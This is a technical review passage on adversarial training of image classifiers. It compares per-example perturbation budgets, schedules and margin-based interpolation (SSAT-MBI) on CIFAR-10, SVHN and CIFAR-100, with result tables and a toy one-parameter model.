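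TART (tangent direction guided adversarial training) is based on the direction of the perturbation instead of the distance to the decision boundary. Natural images fill only a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values. In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, Yi, Lai and Li (2026) split each perturbation into a tangential part, which runs along this surface, and a part that leaves it. They argue that perturbations pointing mostly off the surface bend the decision boundary without teaching the network anything about real images.

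Nobody knows the true surface, so they first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. Small changes to the code produce small changes to the image that stay roughly on the surface. From these changes they build a matrix $A$ of tangent directions for each training image, and the length of the tangential part is

$$\mathrm{TC}_i = \big\| A\,(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}(x_i^{*} - x_i) \big\|$$

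where $x_i^{*}$ is the example after an attack at the maximum radius. In each batch, examples with $\mathrm{TC}_i$ at or above the median keep the maximum radius, and the others get a radius of zero. The program already has both versions of every image, so it never needs to repeat an attack.

Storing the full projection matrix for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take about 1.9 terabytes, at 3,072 × 3,072 numbers per image and four bytes per number. Yi and colleagues instead store two thin matrices per image, which would still take about 120 gigabytes in total if the surface had 100 dimensions. Storing the matrices also rules out random crops and flips, because a cropped or flipped image has different tangent directions.

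### DES and ADES

Two preprints from 2025 go in the opposite direction and give the larger radius to the harder example. Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling (DES), from Mitkiy, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling*, computes three quantities for each image. These are the size of the loss gradient, the entropy of the predicted probabilities (high when the network is unsure) and the variance of the predictions over three passes with randomly disabled neurons. It scales each to between 0 and 1 within the batch, and sets

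$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon_{\min} + \lambda\,\big(\alpha\,\tilde{g}_i + \beta\,\tilde{H}_i + \gamma\,\tilde{u}_i\big)$$

All three tend to be high near the boundary, so an ambiguous image gets close to the maximum radius, which Balaji and colleagues want to avoid. Giving hard images a large radius would make sense if most of them were merely unlearned, but the DES experiments do not separate unlearned images from ambiguous ones.

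DES reports 85.0% clean accuracy and 53.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, against 83.2% and 44.8% for fixed-radius training. These results need independent replication before anyone uses them as evidence. Mitkiy and colleagues give no values for $\epsilon_{\min}$, $\lambda$ or the three weights, so nobody can repeat the main experiment from the description, and they report no variation between runs. Their baselines also disagree with those of Fakorede and colleagues for the same type of network. In the DES table, MMA beats fixed-radius training under AutoAttack by 50.5% to 44.8%, while Fakorede and colleagues found that it loses by 44.52% to 51.92%. The DES paper's reference list also gives the wrong co-authors for both instance adaptive training and MMA.

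ADES, from Mitkiy, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling for Instance-Aware Adversarial Training*, replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, the scheduler. They train the scheduler's parameters $\omega$ together with the classifier's:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon_x(\omega)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

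Nothing in this objective rewards a larger radius, which can only raise the inner maximum or leave it unchanged. The easiest way for the scheduler to lower the loss is therefore to shrink every budget to $\epsilon_{\min}$. If ADES works as well as reported in its abstract, something outside this formula must be keeping the budgets from shrinking.

### What each rule needs

| Method | What sets the radius | Stored per example | Extra work | Image near the boundary |
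|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global schedule | The epoch | Nothing | None | Same radius as all others |
| Customized AT | Success of one attack | One number | Almost none | Budget stops rising |
| Instance adaptive training | One or two trial attacks | One number | The trial attacks | Budget drifts down |
| MMA | Shortest successful perturbation | Nothing required | Bisection search | Radius close to $d_i$ |
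| DAAT | Calibration network's error | One number | Training a second classifier | Budget shrinks |
| Margin-weighted budget | Probabilities on the clean image | Nothing | One forward pass | Smaller radius |
| TART | Direction of the perturbation | Two matrices | 24% more training time | Zero or maximum |
| DES | Gradient, entropy, variance | Nothing | A few extra passes | Larger radius |

Storing one number per image takes little memory (200 kilobytes for CIFAR-10), so memory is a real obstacle only for TART. Trial attacks add a lot of computation, since attacks already account for most of the computation in adversarial training. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues cut the trial attacks from 30 steps to 10 to save time, and training their smallest network still took 92 hours on 64 GPUs. They also kept budgets at or above 4/255.

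Per-example rules also create a feedback loop, because the network's mistakes determine the budgets, which in turn determine what it learns next. An example with a tiny budget gets little robustness training, so it may stay easy to attack and keep its tiny budget. A schedule does not depend on the network's progress, which makes it crude but easy to predict and repeat.

### The average radius and the spread around it

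It helps to split each budget into two parts:

$$\epsilon_i(t) = \bar{\epsilon}(t) + s_i(t), \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(t) = 0$$

Here $\bar{\epsilon}(t)$ is the average over all $n$ examples at epoch $t$, and $s_i(t)$ is example $i$'s deviation from it (not the same $s_i$ as in DAAT). A global schedule sets $\bar{\epsilon}(t)$ and keeps every deviation at zero.

Under most per-example rules, the average radius rises during training even though no schedule sets it. In Customized AT, it starts at zero and climbs as attacks fail, much like a short ramp. In instance adaptive training, it starts at the warm-up value of 8/255 and settles near 11/255, well above the usual fixed radius. Balaji and colleagues also found that the budgets spread out during training, with some far above 8/255 and others below it.

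Other methods contain an explicit schedule. Yang and Xu raise DAAT's tolerance $\rho$ from 0.05 to 0.2 at epoch 75 and to 0.3 at epoch 90, which lets budgets grow. Fakorede and colleagues switch from a radius of 4/255 to their formula after epoch 80. These rules therefore add variation between examples to a global schedule, and comparing them with fixed-radius training cannot isolate the effect of that variation.

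The results of Fakorede and colleagues don't separate the effect of per-example budgets from the effect of the schedule. On a wide residual network, their margin-weighted budgets raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.92% to 54.16%, averaged over three runs, and clean accuracy from 86.21% to 86.82%. But they also trained for 80 epochs at half the target radius, used a radius above the target for many images at the end, and lowered the learning rate at about the same time as the radius changed. A global schedule that jumped from 4/255 to a higher value at epoch 81 might have produced some or all of the gain. Balaji and colleagues compare instance adaptive training, with an average radius of 11/255, only with fixed radii from 1/255 to 8/255.

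TART comes closest to isolating the effect of varying the radius across examples. Half of each batch gets the maximum radius and half gets zero, so with a maximum of 8/255 the average stays at about 4/255. Yi and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on artificial data, using points on a hemisphere embedded in 100 to 400 dimensions. They gave the full radius to the quarter of examples with the largest tangential component and zero to the quarter with the smallest, and left out the rest. They then swapped the radii, which kept the average the same. The first assignment, which follows TART, had higher clean and robust accuracy in all 18 settings. In one setting, clean accuracy was 95.3% against 91.9% for the reverse, and robust accuracy was 63.1% against 57.5%.

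This is good evidence that it can matter which examples get the radius, at least when the geometry is simple and known exactly. The main CIFAR-10 experiment is less clear. It compares TART with fixed-radius training at twice TART's average radius, and some of TART's advantage in clean accuracy probably comes from training on unaltered images half the time.

### Per-example methods under AutoAttack

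In the original evaluation of Customized AT on CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues reported 93.48% clean accuracy and 73.38% accuracy under PGD-20. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 58.56% under PGD-20. They did not report accuracy under AutoAttack, which appeared in the same year.

Ye and colleagues, whose margin-based interpolation competes with Customized AT, later tested Customized AT on CIFAR-10 with all the labels available. It reached 93.31% clean accuracy and 66.11% accuracy under PGD-20, but only 16.76% under AutoAttack. TRADES scored lower on the first two measures, at 82.59% and 55.50%, but reached 50.63% under AutoAttack.

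The table lists this result with other AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10. Testers used different networks and training recipes, so only rows from the same tester are comparable.

| Method | Tester | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Drop from PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customized AT | Ye and colleagues | 93.31 | 66.11 | 16.76 | 49.35 |
| TRADES | Ye and colleagues | 82.59 | 55.50 | 50.63 | 4.87 |
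| MMA | Fakorede and colleagues | 86.29 | 57.12 | 44.52 | 12.60 |
| Margin-weighted budget | Fakorede and colleagues | 86.82 | 59.18 | 54.16 | 5.02 |
| Fixed radius | Fakorede and colleagues | 86.21 | 56.12 | 51.92 | 4.20 |
| DAAT | Yang and Xu | 88.31 | 48.89 | 44.32 | 4.57 |
| Fixed radius | Yang and Xu | 84.66 | 47.83 | 43.66 | 4.17 |
| TART | Yi and colleagues | 83.47 | 37.72 | 36.58 | 1.14 |
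| Fixed radius | Yi and colleagues | 81.53 | 37.06 | 35.89 | 1.17 |

A drop of 49 points is a strong sign of gradient masking, and the most likely cause is label smoothing. Cheng and colleagues observed that smoothing tends to help more against PGD than against the C&W attack, which compares the correct class only with the highest-scoring incorrect class. Their network's accuracy fell from 73.38% under PGD-20 to 61.88% under C&W.

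The cross-entropy gradient may explain this, because it weights each wrong class by its probability. Training on random mixtures of classes may leave those probabilities nearly equal, so that PGD pushes towards all nine wrong classes at once and makes little progress towards any of them. Cheng and colleagues added a C&W term to the training loss, which raised accuracy under C&W to 71.67%, but the network may only have adapted to a second attack.

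They tested for masking, but their tests were poorly suited to finding it. Running PGD for up to 500 steps lowered accuracy by only about two points, which is also what would happen if the extra steps followed the same unhelpful gradients. Customized AT correctly classified 88.66% of adversarial examples made on undefended networks, but this test was far too easy, because an ordinary adversarially trained network scored 85.84% on it and only 52.68% under a direct PGD attack. Their accuracy curve also became quite flat as the attack radius grew, which should have been a warning, because a larger radius gives an attack more ways to succeed.

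Small budgets may also have contributed. The budgets for many images may have stopped well below 8/255, leaving the network with little real robustness at that radius. This would fit the high clean accuracy, which in Cheng and colleagues' own tests was only about two and a half points below the 95.93% of an undefended network. But small budgets cannot explain the score of 66.11% under PGD-20, since PGD easily defeats a network that has no robustness and no masking. The reimplementation may also differ from the original, as its PGD-20 accuracy is seven points lower, but only a very large difference would account for 16.76%.

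Per-example budgets are probably not the main reason some methods lose more accuracy than fixed-radius training between PGD-20 and AutoAttack. When Cheng and colleagues tested per-example budgets and label smoothing separately, neither raised robust accuracy much over standard adversarial training, but combining them did. DAAT, TART and the margin-weighted budgets all lose about as much accuracy between the two attacks as fixed-radius training does. MMA is harder to explain because it loses three times as much as fixed-radius training, even though it doesn't use label smoothing.

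Among the methods with a normal drop, the gains are mostly in clean accuracy. DAAT gained 3.65 points of clean accuracy and 0.66 under AutoAttack, and TART gained 1.94 and 0.69. On Tiny ImageNet, TART gained 3.25 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.23 under AutoAttack. When Yang and Xu raised DAAT's upper bound to 1.25 times the usual radius, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 48.89% to 51.72% and clean accuracy fell from 88.31% to 86.93%. Accuracy therefore depends on the upper bound as well as the rule that sets each budget.

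The strongest direct attack that Balaji and colleagues report against instance adaptive training on CIFAR-10 is PGD with 1,000 steps. On their smaller network, clean accuracy rose from 83.20% to 87.26%, and robust accuracy fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. On the wide network, robust accuracy rose from 44.84% to 46.54%, but accuracy on adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy fell from 62.77% to 58.20%. The two results for the wide network conflict on whether instance adaptive training made it more robust, and AutoAttack would be the obvious way to settle this.

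## Using the schedule as the cap on per-example budgets

A global schedule can work together with per-example budgets by setting the cap, $\epsilon_{\max}(t)$, which is the largest budget any example may receive at epoch $t$. Customized AT and DAAT already cap their budgets, but the cap stays constant throughout training. Ye and colleagues, who named global epsilon scheduling, let the cap change from epoch to epoch.

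They call their algorithm SSAT-MBI, for semi-supervised adversarial training with margin-based interpolation. For each example, it looks for the largest budget $\epsilon_i$ that meets two conditions:

$$\epsilon_i \le \epsilon_{\max}(t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad M(x_i^{\text{adv}}) \le \rho$$

Here $x_i^{\text{adv}}$ is the worst perturbed version of the example within $\epsilon_i$. The margin $M$ measures how far the network's class scores have moved past the decision boundary, and $\rho$ is a small threshold. The first condition depends only on the epoch, while the second depends on the example and the current network.

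### The teacher and its pseudo-labels

SSAT-MBI is designed for datasets in which most images have no label. Robust networks need a lot of training data, and *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes the state of the art as methods that add unlabelled or synthetic images. Ye and colleagues use the same numbers of labels as *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023). They keep 4,000 labels each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is 8% of the training images in each dataset. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they keep 1,000, or about 1.4%.

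Before any adversarial training, they train a teacher network with FixMatch. FixMatch trains the network on labelled images in the ordinary way. For each unlabelled image, it takes the network's prediction on a lightly altered copy and, if the confidence is at least 95%, uses that prediction as the label for a heavily altered copy. The CIFAR-10 teacher is the undefended network from the first section. Its lack of robustness matters little because it only labels clean images.

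The teacher gives each unlabelled image a probability for every class, and these probabilities form the image's pseudo-label, $\tilde{y}_i$. A labelled image has 1 for its true class and 0 for the others. On CIFAR-100, the teacher classifies only 59.72% of test images correctly, so many pseudo-labels there probably favour the wrong class.

### Measuring the margin

The margin uses a softened version of the network's probabilities. Ye and colleagues divide the raw scores by a temperature of 2 before converting them to probabilities $s_k$, which makes them less extreme. For a labelled image, the margin is the highest of these minus the one for the true class:

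$$M(x) = \max_k s_k(x) - s_y(x)$$

The margin is zero while the prediction is correct and positive once it is wrong. Suppose an attacked picture of a bird scores 0.40 for deer and 0.36 for bird. The margin is 0.04, just below the usual threshold of $\rho$ = 0.05. If the attack pushes the scores to 0.42 and 0.34, the margin rises to 0.08, which exceeds the threshold, so the perturbation is too large.

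For an unlabelled image, the algorithm subtracts an average of the scores, weighted by the pseudo-label:

$$M(x) = \max_k s_k(x) - \sum_j \tilde{y}_{j}\, s_j(x)$$

If the teacher is certain, this gives the same result as a true label. If the teacher is uncertain, the margin can be positive even when the network and the teacher prefer the same class. With two classes, a pseudo-label of (0.9, 0.1) and scores of (0.8, 0.2) give a margin of 0.8 − 0.74 = 0.06, which exceeds the threshold before any attack. Uncertain pseudo-labels therefore tend to reduce the budget.

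### The search for a budget

To find the exact budget, the program would have to run a new PGD attack at every radius it wanted to try. SSAT-MBI runs only one attack, at the cap, and then moves the result back towards the clean image:

$$x_i(\alpha) = \alpha\, x_i^{\text{pgd}} + (1-\alpha)\, x_i, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the clean image, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the full attack. At the start of each epoch, the program reads $\epsilon_{\max}(t)$ from the schedule. It then does the following for each image in a batch:

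1. It runs ten PGD steps at the radius $\epsilon_{\max}(t)$ to get $x_i^{\text{pgd}}$.
2. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 for $\alpha$, and computes the margin at the midpoint.
3. If the margin is below $\rho$, the midpoint becomes the new lower end of the interval. Otherwise it becomes the new upper end.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has tested $K$ midpoints, usually three, and takes the upper end of the final interval as $\hat\alpha$.
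5. It computes the interpolated example $x_i^{\text{adv}} = x_i(\hat\alpha)$.

If PGD has reached the edge of the ball, the budget is $\epsilon_i = \hat\alpha\,\epsilon_{\max}(t)$. Since $\hat\alpha$ is at most 1, the budget never exceeds the cap $\epsilon_{\max}(t)$. The training algorithm updates the network after processing the last image in the batch.

Each midpoint takes one forward pass, whereas a new attack would take ten forward and ten backward passes. In the reported timings, an epoch of SSAT-MBI takes about 5% to 9% longer than an epoch of the method it builds on. The program also doesn't need to store budgets, since it computes a new one from the current network each time it processes an image.

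This shortcut relies on two assumptions. The first is that the margin never falls as $\alpha$ rises, for most images that the network classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Binary search needs this because each test discards half of the interval. Ye and colleagues plotted the margin for 20 randomly chosen training images and found that it generally rises, although 20 images are too few to show how common the exceptions are. Uncertain pseudo-labels could cause some of them. In the two-class example above, the margin starts at 0.06, falls to zero at the decision boundary, where the scores are equal, and rises again on the other side. The search could then stop on the near side of the boundary and give the image too small a budget.

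The second assumption is that an interpolated example raises the loss about as much as a new PGD attack at the same smaller radius would. The two-pixel example from the first section shows how they can differ. PGD at a radius of 8 ended at (+8, −5), and halving this gives (+4, −2.5), but PGD at a radius of 4 ended at (+4, −4). The interpolated example is weaker because the radius-8 attack had not yet pushed the second pixel to its limit. Across the training images of all three datasets, however, the ratio of the two losses was mostly close to 1.

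Some images violate the first assumption, but the algorithm still gives them a budget. If the attack at the cap fails, the margin stays low, so the upper end never moves and the budget equals the cap. If the network already misclassifies the clean image by more than $\rho$, every test lowers the upper end, so after three tests the budget is one eighth of the cap.

### A near image and a far image

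Two hypothetical images show when the cap matters. The network is fixed, and the margin at a given radius is assumed to be the same whichever cap the attack used. The margin reaches $\rho$ at a radius of 2.4/255 for the near image and 5.5/255 for the far image. The table gives the three radii the search tests, in units of 1/255, and whether the margin is still below $\rho$ at each.

| Image | Cap | First test | Second test | Third test | Budget |
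|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near (2.4) | 4 | 2, below | 3, above | 2.5, above | 2.5 |
| Near (2.4) | 8 | 4, above | 2, below | 3, above | 3 |
| Far (5.5) | 4 | 2, below | 3, below | 3.5, below | 4 |
| Far (5.5) | 8 | 4, below | 6, above | 5, below | 6 |

At a cap of 4/255, the far image passes all three tests and gets the full 4/255. The cap is binding, since doubling it to 8/255 raises the image's budget to 6/255.

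Neither cap limits the near image's budget, which rises from 2.5/255 to 3/255 only because of rounding. With three tests, the search can only return multiples of one eighth of the cap, so a higher cap puts the possible budgets further apart. With many more tests, the budget would be about 2.4/255 under both caps.

The budgets round up because the printed algorithm returns the upper end of the search interval. This differs slightly from the stated goal, which is the largest $\alpha$ whose margin does not exceed $\rho$. The budget of 3/255 is past the point where the margin reaches $\rho$, so it slightly violates the second condition. The lower end would satisfy the condition, but it would give the far image only 3.5/255 at a cap of 4/255, and no image could reach the cap. Misclassified images would get a budget of zero.

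In a real run, the cap sets the budget for many images. The finished CIFAR-10 network withstands PGD-20 at 8/255 on 56.72% of test images. When the attack fails on an image with a clear label, the search returns the cap, so late in training the cap probably sets the budget for more than half of the images. Early in a ramp, when the cap is very small, it probably sets the budget for most correctly classified images, because few of them lie that close to the decision boundary. Misclassified images receive much less than the cap.

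The same reasoning applies to an overshoot. When the cap rises from 8/255 to 10/255, the near image's budget barely changes, while images that are hard to attack receive the larger radius. Ye and colleagues hope an overshoot will help with these harder images.

Some independent evidence supports giving large radii to easy images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, split each training batch into four groups by the network's confidence and raised the radius for one group from 8/255 to 16/255. The group with the highest confidence tolerated this, but raising the radius for the group with the lowest confidence, most of which the network misclassified, was more likely to cause catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in which the network resists only the attack used in training. With 32 smaller groups, cutting the radius to 4/255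 for only the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under ten-step PGD by 0.47. However, they trained with a one-step attack, which makes such collapses much more likely than PGD-10 does. Their own method also varies each budget around a constant 8/255, so it does not test a moving cap.

Another way to combine a schedule with separate budgets is to multiply them. RobustLT, the method of Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, gives each class its own radius, with larger radii for rare classes, and ramps them all up together:

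$$\epsilon_y(t) = \min\left(\frac{t-1}{\beta T},\, 1\right)\epsilon_y$$

Here $t$ counts training iterations, $T$ is their total number and $\beta$ is the fraction of training that the ramp takes. Suppose a common class has a final radius of 4/255 and a rare one 12/255. Halfway up the ramp, multiplying by the schedule gives them 2/255 and 6/255, so the ratio stays at three to one. A cap of 4/255 would instead give both classes 4/255. The cap reduces the spread between examples because it cuts only the large budgets, whereas multiplication shrinks every budget early in training.

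### The uninterpolated example in the loss

The network also trains on the full attack. The loss in Ye and colleagues' method has one term for the clean image and two consistency terms:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(x_i, \tilde{y}_i) + \lambda\Big[\beta\, D(x_i, x_i^{\text{adv}}) + (1-\beta)\, D(x_i, x_i^{\text{pgd}})\Big]$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the network's predictions for two inputs differ. The weight $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in RobustLT) splits the consistency loss between a term for the interpolated example and a term for the full attack.

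If $\beta = 1$, the full attack drops out of the loss and the cap acts only as an upper bound on the budgets. If $\beta < 1$, every image also trains on the full attack at the cap, even if its own budget is much smaller. The main CIFAR-10 experiment uses $\beta = 0.4$, so at a cap of 8/255 the near image trains at 3/255 with 40% of the consistency weight and at 8/255 with the other 60%. During an overshoot, the larger radius rises to 10/255. The SVHN experiments use $\beta = 0.5$, and only the CIFAR-100 experiments use $\beta = 1$.

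The full attack is meant to protect accuracy under AutoAttack. When Ye and colleagues varied $\beta$ on CIFAR-10, larger values raised clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20, but accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at $\beta = 0.4$. The interpolated examples seem too weak to provide enough robustness on their own. Raising $\rho$ makes them stronger, and with $\beta = 1$ this raised accuracy under AutoAttack but lowered clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20. With $\beta = 0.4$, a threshold of 0.05 gave the best robustness under both attacks.

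The threshold also changes during training. On CIFAR-10, it doubles from 0.05 to 0.1 at epoch 75, which allows larger budgets for images near the boundary. In the main run, the cap falls from 10/255 back to 8/255 at epoch 70, so the budgets of images near the boundary can rise soon after those of images far from it have fallen.

### Benchmark results

Ye and colleagues add their method to two existing losses. The first is Robust Self-Training (RST), which applies the TRADES loss to labels and pseudo-labels. Without interpolation and with a constant cap, SSAT-MBI is the same as RST, so RST is the right baseline.

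The second is SRST-AWR, from Yang and colleagues, which multiplies each image's consistency term by a weight:

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_c \tilde{y}_c\, p_c(x) + 1 - \sum_c \tilde{y}_c\, p_c(x^{\text{pgd}})\Big]$$

Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 1 for an image, and the network gives it 0.9 on the clean image. If an attack lowers the network's probability to 0.3, the weight is 0.8, and if it only lowers it to 0.85, the weight is about 0.53. The loss therefore puts more weight on images that the network classifies well when they are clean but poorly when they are attacked. The loss also includes label smoothing and a term that pulls the network's predictions towards the teacher's.

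The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, with AutoAttack at 8/255. The networks are wide residual networks of various sizes.

| Dataset | Loss | Clean: baseline | Clean: with SSAT-MBI | AutoAttack: baseline | AutoAttack: with SSAT-MBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RST | 82.65 | 83.31 | 50.68 | 51.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | SRST-AWR | 84.21 | 84.61 | 51.67 | 52.00 |
| SVHN | RST | 91.07 | 91.40 | 49.12 | 49.83 |
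| SVHN | SRST-AWR | 90.98 | 93.68 | 45.00 | 53.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | RST | 50.60 | 50.65 | 26.18 | 26.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | SRST-AWR | 53.45 | 53.99 | 25.10 | 25.79 |

Both measures improve in all six comparisons, but five of the six gains under AutoAttack are between 0.21 and 0.71 points. The teacher's quality matters more. When Yang and colleagues replaced an RST teacher trained only on labelled images with one trained by FixMatch, CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.69% to 49.32%.

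The gain of 8.21 points on SVHN is probably inflated. The baseline varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.16 points, and the gain is only 2.37 points over the 50.84% that Yang and colleagues reported for the same method, network type and number of labels. Their published CIFAR-100 results, 54.25% clean and 25.58% under AutoAttack, are also better than the rerun. Compared with those, SSAT-MBI gains only 0.21 points under AutoAttack and loses 0.26 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the published and rerun results nearly agree under AutoAttack, at 51.72% and 51.67%, but the published clean accuracy of 84.56% reduces SSAT-MBI's clean gain from 0.40 points to 0.05.

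With the SRST-AWR loss on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the SSAT-MBI runs are also shorter than the baseline runs. They last 120 epochs and cut the learning rate once, while the baseline runs last 200 epochs and cut it twice. These comparisons therefore don't isolate the effect of the schedule and the interpolation.

Ye and colleagues also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with all the labels, where it needs no teacher. Adding it to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 82.59% to 84.65% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.63% to 50.99%. Friendly adversarial training (FAT), an earlier method that also looks for examples just past the boundary, reached 84.23% and 50.70%. Customized AT and MMA did much worse under AutoAttack. In a separate comparison on a smaller network, the method reached 49.92% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.83% for DAAT. Ye and colleagues report no standard deviations for these results,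 and differences of 0.1 to 0.4 points are about as large as the variation between seeds in the semi-supervised runs.

### Crossing the schedule with interpolation

The CIFAR-10 ablations test each schedule with and without interpolation to separate the effect of the schedule from that of interpolation. The linear ramp reaches 8/255 at epoch 60. The overshoot schedule peaks at 10/255, at epoch 70 with the RST loss and at epoch 60 with SRST-AWR. Each entry is a mean over three seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

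| Loss | Schedule | Interpolation | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RST | Constant | No | 82.65 (0.18) | 55.94 (0.12) | 50.68 (0.13) |
| RST | Linear | No | 83.28 (0.09) | 56.29 (0.19) | 50.66 (0.05) |
| RST | Overshoot | No | 82.54 (0.18) | 56.40 (0.09) | 50.85 (0.05) |
| RST | Constant | Yes | 82.78 (0.25) | 56.02 (0.20) | 50.90 (0.22) |
| RST | Linear | Yes | 83.85 (0.31) | 56.34 (0.14) | 50.52 (0.21) |
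| RST | Overshoot | Yes | 83.31 (0.25) | 56.72 (0.02) | 51.21 (0.15) |
| SRST-AWR | Constant | No | 84.21 (0.29) | 55.35 (0.14) | 51.67 (0.18) |
| SRST-AWR | Linear | No | 84.36 (0.13) | 55.93 (0.10) | 51.86 (0.28) |
| SRST-AWR | Overshoot | No | 83.18 (0.26) | 55.69 (0.22) | 51.77 (0.16) |
| SRST-AWR | Constant | Yes | 84.35 (0.11) | 55.63 (0.17) | 51.68 (0.14) |
| SRST-AWR | Linear | Yes | 85.46 (0.05) | 56.02 (0.09) | 51.87 (0.11) |
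| SRST-AWR | Overshoot | Yes | 84.61 (0.01) | 55.92 (0.18) | 52.00 (0.08) |

With the RST loss, the overshoot and interpolation together raise accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.53 points. Each accuracy is a mean of three runs, so its standard error is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{3}$, and the standard error of the gain is about 0.11. The gain is therefore probably real, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

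Ye and colleagues go further and claim that the two techniques work synergistically. This means that the combined gain should be larger than the sum of the separate gains. Under AutoAttack, the overshoot alone adds 0.17 points and interpolation alone adds 0.22, so without any synergy the combination should reach 51.07%. It reached 51.21%, which is 0.14 points more. The same calculation for every schedule and measure is

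$$S = A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{schedule}} - A_{\text{interpolation}} + A_{\text{neither}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy and a positive $S$ indicates synergy. The table gives $S$ in percentage points with its approximate standard error.

| Loss | Schedule | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RST | Overshoot | +0.64 ± 0.25 | +0.24 ± 0.14 | +0.14 ± 0.17 |
| RST | Linear | +0.44 ± 0.26 | −0.03 ± 0.19 | −0.36 ± 0.19 |
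| SRST-AWR | Overshoot | +1.29 ± 0.23 | −0.05 ± 0.21 | +0.22 ± 0.17 |
| SRST-AWR | Linear | +0.96 ± 0.20 | −0.19 ± 0.15 | 0.00 ± 0.22 |

There is no clear synergy for robust accuracy. The eight values are small and mixed in sign, and none is as large as two standard errors. A synergy of 0.2 points could still exist, but three seeds are too few to detect it.

For clean accuracy, however, all four values are positive, and the two for SRST-AWR are about five standard errors from zero. The four are not fully independent, because both schedules share the same two rows with a constant cap. The SRST-AWR rows with neither technique and with both also repeat the main results, which come from runs of 200 and 120 epochs, so part of the apparent synergy could come from the length of training. The RST rows don't have this problem, but their evidence is weaker.

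The overshoot raised clean accuracy only when the runs also used interpolation. Without interpolation, it lowered clean accuracy from 82.65% to 82.54% with the RST loss, which is within the noise, and from 84.21% to 83.18% with SRST-AWR. One possible reason is that the larger radius mainly harms images near the boundary, and interpolation gives those images a weaker perturbation in part of the loss. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the linear ramp also shows some synergy with interpolation even though its cap never exceeds 8/255.

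Interpolation does not always improve robustness either. With the RST loss and a linear ramp, it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.66% to 50.52%. With SRST-AWR, it changed this accuracy by only 0.01 points under both the constant cap and the linear ramp.

The better cap for the interpolated method depends on the loss. With RST, the overshoot is 0.69 points more accurate than the linear ramp under AutoAttack but 0.54 points less accurate on clean examples. With SRST-AWR, the overshoot gains only 0.13 points under AutoAttack and loses 0.85 points of clean accuracy, so the linear ramp is probably better there.

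## Why a small radius at the start may help

Liu and colleagues argue that a large radius makes the training objective harder to optimise, both for a network that has barely started learning and for one that is close to a minimum. They illustrate the problem with a one-parameter model. Increasing the radius gradually lets training start with an easier objective and progress to the hard one.

### A model with one parameter

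The model has one weight, $\theta$, and one training input, $x = 1$. Its loss is $\log(1 + e^{\theta x})$, which falls towards zero as $\theta$ decreases, so ordinary training lowers $\theta$ indefinitely.

Now let an attacker change the input to $1 + \delta$ with $|\delta| \le \epsilon$. The loss rises with $\theta(1+\delta)$, so the worst choice is $\delta = \epsilon$ when $\theta$ is positive and $\delta = -\epsilon$ when it is negative. Either way, the attack adds $\epsilon|\theta|$ to the exponent:

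$$g_\epsilon(\theta) = \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} \log\big(1 + e^{\theta(1+\delta)}\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{\theta + \epsilon|\theta|}\big)$$

At $\theta = 0$ the model is a constant classifier that gives both classes a probability of one half for every input. The slope of $\log(1+e^u)$ at $u = 0$ is one half, so the worst-case loss has a slope of $(1-\epsilon)/2$ just to the left of $\theta = 0$ and $(1+\epsilon)/2$ just to the right.

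| Radius | Slope left of zero | Slope right of zero | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | As $\theta \to -\infty$ |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | As $\theta \to -\infty$ |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | At $\theta = 0$ |

At a radius of 0.6, the best solution is the same as without an attack, but a weight just below zero moves towards it two and a half times more slowly. At a radius of 1.2, the attacker can move the input from 1 to −0.2, and any weight that classifies 1 correctly misclassifies −0.2. The loss therefore rises on both sides of zero, and the constant classifier is optimal.

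The kink at zero also prevents gradient descent from settling. At a radius of 1.2 and a step size of 0.5, a weight of 0.05 jumps to −0.53, takes eleven small steps to get back above zero, and then jumps away again. This happens because the slope is never close to zero on either side of the kink, whereas gradients are small around a smooth minimum.

### Linear models

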